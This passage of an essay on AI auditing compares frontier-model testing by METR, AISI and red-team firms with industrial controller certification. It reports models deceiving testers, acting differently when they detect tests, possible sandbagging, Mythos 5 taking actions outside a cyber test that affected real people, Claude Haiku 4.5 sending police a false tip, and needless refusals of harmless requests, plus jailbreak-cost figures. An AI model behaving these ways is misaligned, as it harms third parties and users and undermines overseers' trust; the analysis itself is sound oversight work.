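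Stricter enforcement alone would produce more audits that a program choosing at random could pass, while better audits would not help people who apply to an employer that never commissions one. The city could cheaply fix much of the problem of missing audits by requiring employers to declare which hiring software they use and, if they think the law doesn't cover it, to explain why. The EU's AI Act already requires something similar of providers who decide that their system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list.

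## Testing frontier models before release

In the United States and the EU, a company can release a frontier model without outside approval. The nearest thing to certification is voluntary testing. Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model that can exceed 200 pages. They also let a few outside organisations test some of their models, often before release.

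The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier systems since November 2023. CAISI does similar work in the United States, although the DeepSeek models in its published comparison had already been released. Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures how much work AI can do by itself, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. Developers also hire security companies to attack their models' safeguards.

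What a tester can learn depends on what the developer provides:

- The finished model, with its safeguards on, shows what an ordinary customer or attacker could get from it.
- A version without safeguards shows what the model is able to do, which matters if somebody steals it or gets past the safeguards.
- The model's reasoning, which it writes out before answering, may show that it cheated or that it recognised the test.
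- Internal documents and interviews with staff show how the developer itself uses the model and what it has noticed.

Developers usually grant this kind of access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include staff of METR and Apollo. The paper adds that developers can substantially influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. Manufacturers have similar influence under the Common Criteria, but at least the security target is public.

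### METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted users can get direct access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair includes a statement from METR, which had examined whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, an ability that might greatly speed up AI development.

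METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could see its reasoning. METR tested it on an open-ended research project, a contest to train a small language model with limited resources, and a set of arguments to assess. The model did much better than Anthropic's earlier public models in the training contest, but worse than human experts on the other two tests, which needed more judgement.

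These tests only supplemented METR's main evidence, much of which came from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers.

METR called its assessment preliminary and disclosed its limits. It thought Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for tasks like the training contest. It did not assess how Anthropic calculates AI's effect on the company's productivity, and it used a source it could not disclose. According to a footnote, METR did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

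The system card's summary says that Mythos 5.1 accelerates Anthropic's research in line with current trends, and that METR's findings were "consistent with this assessment", almost the same words Anthropic had used about METR's tests of the previous model, Mythos 5. The summary fairly describes METR's overall conclusion, but it omits METR's finding that the training contest was consistent with an above-trend increase in some of the relevant skills.

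The agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR worked from much of the same information as Anthropic. If Anthropic had misread its benchmark results or overlooked something important, METR could easily have made the same mistake.

METR's footnote is a disclaimer, and METR does not object in its statement to how Anthropic uses its work. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing the findings with their footnotes, because readers can compare them with the summary. Readers can't make that comparison when a Common Criteria laboratory keeps its report private. But a customer who reads only Anthropic's summary might well think METR had checked the model against Anthropic's threshold.

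### Attempts to break Fable 5.1's safeguards

Anthropic also reported attacks by three outside organisations on Fable 5.1's protections against misuse for hacking.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete working attack using Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
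| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 questions | No working attack, and useful answers to two of the questions |

Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on its test, about as long as Forescout estimates a thorough functional test of a controller takes, but it was trying to defeat the protections. That is only about two weeks' work for one person, and 37 hobbyists trying for two hours each would spend the same total time.

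If a tester had the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work, 74 hours without success would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average search time below about 25 hours. It would not rule out an average of 30 hours. The result is good evidence that Fable 5.1 is hard to break, but it doesn't show that a determined group would fail.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and decided that its policy allowed what the model had done in every case. In four cases the testers ended up with a working attack, but Anthropic says Fable 5.1 did not supply the critical steps. This resembles the disputes between Forescout and the manufacturers over what counted as a vulnerability. Anthropic wrote the policy, hired the testers and judged whether the model's behavior broke the policy. It may be right about all 11 cases, and it published the number,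 but readers have only its account of them.

The wording differs again in the summary, which reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Anthropic defines severity by how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. A powerful jailbreak that was very hard to find might therefore not count as critical. The wording in the main text is more careful, and describes jailbreaking the safeguards as something that appears to be extremely difficult but not impossible.

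### The UK institute's tests of hacking ability

AISI has focused on cybersecurity in its work on 2026 models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ranked it among the strongest models it had seen at cyber tasks. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported AISI's results on a simulated network alongside five of its own tests. Anthropic concluded that the model was better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5.

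In one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

AISI published a report on the incident in August and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. At the end of September, it resumed most of its work with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

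Industrial controllers don't search for other targets while they are being tested. AISI had allowed the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting that access makes the test safer but could make the model look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

AISI acknowledged in earlier work that it may underestimate what models can do. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model was deliberately performing badly. It found none, but said its method could miss such behaviour. In a few cases, a model detected that it was being tested and acted differently.

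### A universal jailbreak for every system

AISI also has the result closest to Forescout's finding that every product had a trivial flaw. In December 2025, AISI announced in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by then, but it may not have tried to jailbreak all of them.

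The controllers' flaws were trivial, whereas the best-protected AI systems took considerable effort to break. AISI compared how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first. Experts needed more than seven hours to break the second and had to develop a new jailbreak.

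The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, but the comparison covers only two systems, which may have come from different developers, and one topic, which is among the most heavily defended.

The 40-fold figure also compares reusing an old attack with inventing a new one. The 10 minutes don't include the time somebody had already spent discovering the first system's weakness. If that discovery took three hours, the total time needed for an attack only slightly more than doubled. The second system was still better protected, because an attacker could not look up a method that worked, but "40-fold" probably exaggerates how much harder it was to break from scratch.

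Progress was also uneven, and some other recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that models anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A customer who assumed the seven hours applied to fraud or hacking would be making the same mistake as a buyer who thought Achilles covered logins.

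Customers also cannot assume that a more capable model is safer. In data from a public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

AISI warns that testers cannot judge how dangerous a model is only by whether it answers harmful requests. The answer could be wrong, or a novice might not be able to use it. A universal jailbreak therefore shows that the safeguards failed, but testers need other tests to establish how much harm the model could then do.

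### What the cost of an attack adds to a pass or fail

If AISI had recorded only whether a universal jailbreak existed, both systems would have failed and the results would not have distinguished them. The time an expert needed shows which system was harder to break and helps people judge who could afford the attack. If an expert costs $200 an hour, the first jailbreak cost about $33 and the second about $1,400. The higher price might discourage a bored teenager, but a criminal gang or a state could easily pay it. A product can therefore become much harder to attack and still be cheap to attack.

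The certificates for control equipment had no comparable measure. Achilles recorded only a pass, and the security levels in IEC 62443 don't express an attacker's resources in hours or money. Because the requirement for British payment terminals was a specific figure, $25,000, anyone could see how far the terminals fell short. It is much harder to prove that a product doesn't resist an attacker with "moderate resources".

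In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's attacks did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though other attacks might.

FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so its results are easier to compare than most. AISI's seven hours and Trajectory Labs' 74 do not show that safeguards became at least ten times stronger, because the two groups of testers worked on different topics, had different skills and defined success differently.

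Even a careful measurement of the effort needed to jailbreak a model applies mainly to the first attacker. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. If the model is downloadable, the developer can't block the jailbreak in copies that people already have. The effort also depends on the attacker's skill. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts, while a better team might be faster.

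AISI argues that safeguards are worth the trouble even if experts can always break them, because they delay misuse. The cost of developing a model with a given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually appear in models with poor safeguards or none. If the leading models are hard to misuse until then, governments and companies have time to prepare.

### What happens after a bad result

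Outside testers cannot block a release. Anthropic says their findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions, but the company makes those decisions. In 2025 Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often in tests. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

In the clearest change to a release in 2026, Anthropic decided in April not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much. It gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Two months later, it released Fable 5, the public form of a somewhat stronger model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "made safe for general use". A weaker model answers in place of Fable 5 on some dangerous topics, and sometimes on harmless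 requests, in under 5% of sessions on average.

The tests led Anthropic to delay the model's release and change the model, which is more than most of the controller assessments are known to have achieved. As a result, the public had to wait, and the model needlessly refused some requests. But Anthropic chose these measures voluntarily, and a company under more commercial pressure could have found the same abilities and released the model immediately.

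The incidents in cybersecurity tests had a milder effect. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models' own behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", saying that the incidents had made it less certain. It released Mythos 5.1 the following month.

A developer that sets its own thresholds also decides when a model has crossed them. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below its threshold for automated research partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. By November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic still decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold.

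In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with that decision but accepted Anthropic's judgements on biological weapons and on the model's own behaviour. The decision was defensible because the estimate of 1.9 is below two, but it was a close call because the range reaches three, and Anthropic was judging itself. Mowshowitz also wanted to know what result would have crossed the biological threshold. Unless a developer fixes a figure in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it has moved the threshold.

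The US government also influences releases informally. In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 and was beginning to choose which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. A company waiting for access may see little difference between formal approval and a request that developers follow, but a formal process would normally have published criteria, and a developer could challenge a refusal.

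### Who gets to test

The same government briefly affected who could examine the models. AISI had taken part in pre-release tests of Anthropic's earlier models but was left out for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). AISI had paused its most dangerous cyber tests at the time, so it might not have been able to do all its usual work anyway.

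Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), citing Politico, quotes a US official who justified the request by saying "they're American companies". The companies had already launched all three on 22 September.

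By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, again includes a section on AISI's tests.

An ISASecure certificate requires an assessment, so a buyer who sees the certificate knows that an assessor examined the product. But frontier models go on sale whether or not AISI has tested them. A customer choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would have had to read both system cards, or follow the news, to learn that AISI, which has the most successful record of breaking safeguards, had tested only one of them before release.

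## Certificates AI companies hold and audits proposed for them

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a certificate for a frontier model, but several AI companies hold certificates and show them to customers. The best-known certificate covers how a company manages its AI, and a company can earn it even if its models don't resist jailbreaks.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard for managing AI. A company that follows it writes policies for building and using AI, decides who is responsible for what, assesses the risks and reviews the results. An outside certifier checks that the company does these things. The certifier may ask for evidence that the company tests its models, but the standard doesn't set a score that a model must reach. Anaplan, a business software company, compares the standard with the older ISO 27001, which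 certifies how an organisation manages information security rather than any one piece of software. Anaplan lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

The certificate resembles the one for development processes under part 4-1 of IEC 62443, and buyers can misread it in the same way. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4 or any of the Mythos models. It called the certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for handling risks, and said the framework included rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. Anthropic claimed only to have such a framework, but a hurried reader could easily think that Schellman, the certifier, had checked how Claude behaves.

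IBM went a little further and wrote that its certification "applies to IBM Granite language models", although the certificate covers the management system for Granite. Anyone can download these models and retrain them or remove their safeguards, and IBM's management system has no control over those copies.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, such as who can log in to its servers and how it protects customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Brundage and colleagues say some leading AI developers hire SOC 2 auditors. Good controls make a model harder to steal, which matters because a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards. But a SOC 2 auditor does not try to jailbreak the model, and Brundage and colleagues say security checks designed for AI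 are far less developed.

### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to certifying a product. It calls for outsiders to try to make the agent misbehave. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, created the standard.

An insurer has a better reason to test carefully than a Common Criteria laboratory does, because it pays when a product it has approved causes damage. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI Underwriting Company, call insurers "natural principals" for auditors, meaning the right parties to hire them. But the policy limit caps an insurer's losses. If a policy pays up to $50 million and an AI agent causes $1 billion of damage, the insurer bears 5% of the loss. It therefore has good reason to look for ordinary failures and much less reason to look for catastrophic ones. Refinery owners are in a similar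 position, because they bear only a small share of the cost of a national fuel shortage. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to help mainly with everyday risks from using AI.

Most companies that sell agents build them on another company's model. A weakness in that model can affect all the agents built on it, as a flaw in VxWorks can affect many controllers. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

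### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents, of faking them. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company invented evidence and wrote conclusions that audit firms simply approved. Delve disputes the claims. It says the reports resemble one another because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, have since announced that they are moving to competitors.

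Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, since two small companies that rent servers from the same provider may have nearly identical controls. Identical test results, or records of meetings that never took place, would be much stronger evidence.

If the allegations are true, this failure is worse than most of those involving controllers. An Achilles certificate was narrow but usually true, because the manufacturer had to put a real device on the test bench and keep it running. A SOC 2 auditor relies heavily on documents. When software can produce convincing documents for any company, a careless company can get a good report for the same price as a careful one, and buyers can no longer use the report to tell them apart. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may also face legal trouble.

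### Auditing the whole company

The most detailed proposal for something better is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want outside auditors with access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers companies whose models are at most a year behind the best and are not available to download.

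The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues would examine the whole company for these risks, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while the company uses a riskier model internally.
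- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the audit, so the audited system is no longer the one in use.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together.
- The public product is well protected, but a thief can get at the model through the company's own network.

This approach would probably have exposed the problem with the IBM 4758, whose certificate did not cover the banking software. It would also have raised questions about Siemens's software controller, which ran on the same computer as an uncertified copy of Windows.

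Such an audit takes a lot of work, though. Forescout spent months on a single complex control system, and a frontier developer has many models, thousands of changing settings and a large network. An auditor who has to cover all of that in a few weeks may end up just reading policies, which is roughly what an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier already does.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means that the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

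| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its reasoning, some internal documents | Most of what the company states is true |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records, interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
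| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant messages, and the right to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat |

At level 1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries some attacks and interviews a few key people. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss abilities that take skill to bring out, and would almost certainly miss anything the company deliberately hid. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 look similar.

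At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether the company did them as described. The auditor can also remove the safeguards, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks should catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but not a well-hidden training run.

A level 2 audit would have caught many of the controllers' worst flaws. An auditor with the design documents for Siemens's WinCC OA could have seen that only the client program checked the password by default, and an auditor with the specification of a proprietary protocol would not have needed to reverse-engineer it. A level 1 auditor sees a system mainly from outside, as Wurldtech saw a controller, and could still miss such flaws.

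Level 3 adds continuous monitoring and an account of how the company uses its computing power, so that it can't secretly train a large model. At level 4, auditors would also take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

Neither level was feasible when they wrote. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

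A shortage of people is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money. Brundage and colleagues give very uncertain estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and the top levels would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, auditing five leading developers would cost $25 million a year. Brundage and colleagues also estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI.

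### How people could misread the levels

The controller certificates suggest that customers will ignore the word "limited". Peterson expected buyers to assume that a product certified at ISASecure's level 1 had basic protections that level 1 did not require. Similarly, a developer with a level 1 audit could advertise that independent auditors had examined its safety, without mentioning that the auditors had mostly relied on what the developer told them.

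Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to state the level, the scope and any exclusions in every report. A company could publish a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. METR could have used such a statement to object when Anthropic's summary of METR's work on Mythos 5.1 left out the finding about faster progress in some skills.

AI Assurance Levels also differ in meaning from the IEC 62443 levels on controllers, where a higher level means more security features but not necessarily a harder test. An AI Assurance Level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, regardless of the findings. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a buyer who sees "level 3" in an advertisement still has to read the auditor's conclusion.

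A high assurance level also doesn't guarantee that the auditor checked the right things. Achilles certification involved thorough tests for crashes but none for forged commands. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Auditors would draw on laws, industry practice and the company's own policies, so a company with a vague policy could pass a very thorough check of whether it follows that policy.

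They protect against this mainly by letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the audit when they notice a problem. An Achilles tester with that freedom could have sent the controller a correctly formed stop command and reported that the controller stopped.

### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. The auditor would record the model version, the safeguards and the way of offering the model to customers that each conclusion depends on. If any of these changed significantly, the certificate would automatically be suspended or downgraded until someone reviewed it. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arose, and use software to watch for changes in the meantime.

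Some of that software does not depend on the company's honesty. One early project, stampr-AI, sends questions to a model through its public interface and looks for changes in a statistical "fingerprint" of the answers.

Under these rules, a manufacturer could hardly keep extending a certificate based on old criteria, as Honeywell did for a safety controller in 2024, without explaining why the old conclusion still held. A customer who switched WinCC OA to its weaker login would also no longer meet the certificate's conditions, although someone would have to notice the change.

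It is hard to decide which changes to a system should require a new review. If every change counts, a developer that changes its system every week will never have a current certificate when each review takes two weeks. Owners of Common Criteria products already face a similar problem, since installing a security patch can leave them with an uncertified product. If only very large changes count, a certificate can remain valid after it no longer describes the system accurately. Brundage and colleagues say that the industry has not agreed on which changes should count.

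A conclusion can also become wrong when the product has not changed. Infineon's chips generated keys in the same faulty way before and after researchers discovered how to break those keys. Expiry rules for AI would therefore need to cover new attacks as well as new versions, so that a published jailbreak triggers a review of every system it might work on.

### Who pays, and who checks the auditors

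AI evaluators currently get their money from charitable donations and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. They would forbid lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require everyone else involved to disclose theirs, and impose a waiting period on people changing jobs between an auditor and its clients.

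They also don't want any auditor to depend on one client. In other industries, regulators start to worry when a client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% from each, and would need at least seven to get below 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor, so an auditor would need other work or a higher limit.

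It would be simpler for someone other than the audited company to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They don't choose between these because there is little evidence about which works best, but at level 3 they would not let the audited company pay. This would remove much of the pressure that led manufacturers to shop around for lenient Common Criteria laboratories.

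Independent funding would make evaluators less dependent on the developer, but they would still need its permission to examine its next model. Brundage and colleagues recognise that this may discourage harsh criticism. Evaluators therefore need a right of access as well.

To keep auditors honest, they propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It would set standards, inspect audits and take away the accreditation of bad auditors. It could also give a second auditor the same access and check whether the two reached the same conclusion. Nobody outside ISASecure can easily make that comparison for a controller, because the laboratories' reports are private.

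Common Criteria authorities had much the same power over laboratories and apparently never used it, partly because using it would have cast doubt on certificates they had issued themselves. A separate oversight body would have less reason to hold back. But if only three or four organisations can audit a frontier model, revoking one accreditation could leave developers with nobody to hire, and the body might hesitate for that reason. Financial auditing still has problems with conflicts of interest, even with the American board in place.

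### Evaluators need staff who will talk to them

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much an outside evaluator depends on a company's employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

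The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break reasonable rules while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. An evaluator who hears fewer doubts from staff could wrongly conclude that there are fewer problems.

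Brundage and colleagues would rely on interviews at every level, and by level 3 the auditor could question anyone relevant. They also recommend written agreements on what auditors may see, quick mediation of disputes, and protected channels for employees who think the company is hiding something. An agreement that also set out what each employee could tell the auditor would protect the company's secrets and give an employee in Korbak's position a rule to cite. Such an agreement would be more convincing if the law required it, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

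### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires them to hire an outside auditor, although California's requires them to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules generally require companies to have safety policies but specify little about what the policies must achieve. A developer can therefore comply by publishing a weak policy and following it.

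In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would go further. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republican representatives introduced it on 23 July, with a Democrat among the cosponsors. Its requirements, which increase with the size of the developer, include independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports. The bill would also replace differing state laws with national standards. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

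Uniform standards would spare companies from doing similar paperwork for many states, but would also make any weakness in the federal audit harder to correct. If the audit resembled ISASecure's original level 1, California could not simply require a better one.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, says its proposal goes beyond the Californian and New York laws by requiring regular risk reports and an independent evaluator who publishes a review of them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Assigning evaluators is more important than prohibiting financial ties, because a fee is itself a financial tie, and it matters less when the company can't choose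 who receives it.

Another plan from the same month would have CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. If the government gave CAISI too few staff to meet its deadlines, the evaluation requirement would therefore only delay releases briefly.

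The institute also questions why this plan would build a private industry of assessors from nothing for only about five frontier developers, when a government team might be quicker and more independent. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because they don't want one institution to have too much power over AI, and because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology.

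The record gives some support to both public and private testing. The Orange Book's government evaluators had little reason to be lenient, but they were slow. Governments also have their own interests, as when the White House briefly tried to keep new American models away from AISI. A developer could use both a public and a private tester, so that neither commercial nor political interests alone decide the result.

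### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked for stricter rules. In September he wrote that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reads this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that this has begun.

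Embedded evaluators could provide part of what Brundage and colleagues want at their top levels. They point out that American regulators already place inspectors inside large banks and nuclear power stations. An evaluator who is there every day may notice that a written safety rule isn't being followed, which a visiting auditor could miss.

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements:

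- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days.
- The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

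The 60-day waiting period would also give evaluators about 43 weekdays to work, whereas METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. The second point matters because some proposals would give developers legal protection in return for an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Developers could then use a certificate against victims in court, as happened to British cardholders.

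*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the essay got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

This worry is reasonable, because lock makers and smartcard makers influenced the standards in their industries. A large company can also afford an embedded evaluator more easily than a start-up.

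Sacks made a more specific objection in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will exceed that threshold, eventually including many that are far behind the leaders.

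A moving threshold would answer much of this objection. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a model stops being frontier AI once it falls more than a year behind the best. That would exempt most start-ups, but how far a model lags is harder to measure than the amount of computing, and the threshold could exempt a model that is still dangerous. The charge of capture is also weaker against the plan's licensed testers and government power to block releases. Both would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its competitors, provided that Anthropic did not choose the tests.

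Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks the waiting period should be longer and would prefer to pause AI research while seeking an agreement with China. He also doubts that a well-defined procedure can keep arguments out of decisions to block a model, because the science of assessing these risks is not good enough yet. He would still give the government the power to block models, since he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

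## How an AI model differs from a controller as a thing to certify

Lifland's doubt about the science hardly applies to controllers. A competent tester knows how to test whether a PLC checks who is sending it commands, and certification missed that flaw mostly because it didn't require the test. With an AI model, even a careful assessor with plenty of time can reach the wrong answer, and this widens the gap between certified and actual security. But models also have some advantages over controllers that narrow the gap.

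### No complete specification

An engineer can write down what a PLC should do, such as keep a tank at a certain level and accept commands only from certain workstations. If it accepts commands from any other source, it has a defect. People use a general-purpose model for jobs its developer never thought of, so nobody can write a full list of what it should and shouldn't do.

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form, and the model used it to submit an invented sighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited several things, including entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Most people would say the model shouldn't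 have sent the tip, but an assessor who had only the written instructions would have to decide whether a false tip counts as destructive.

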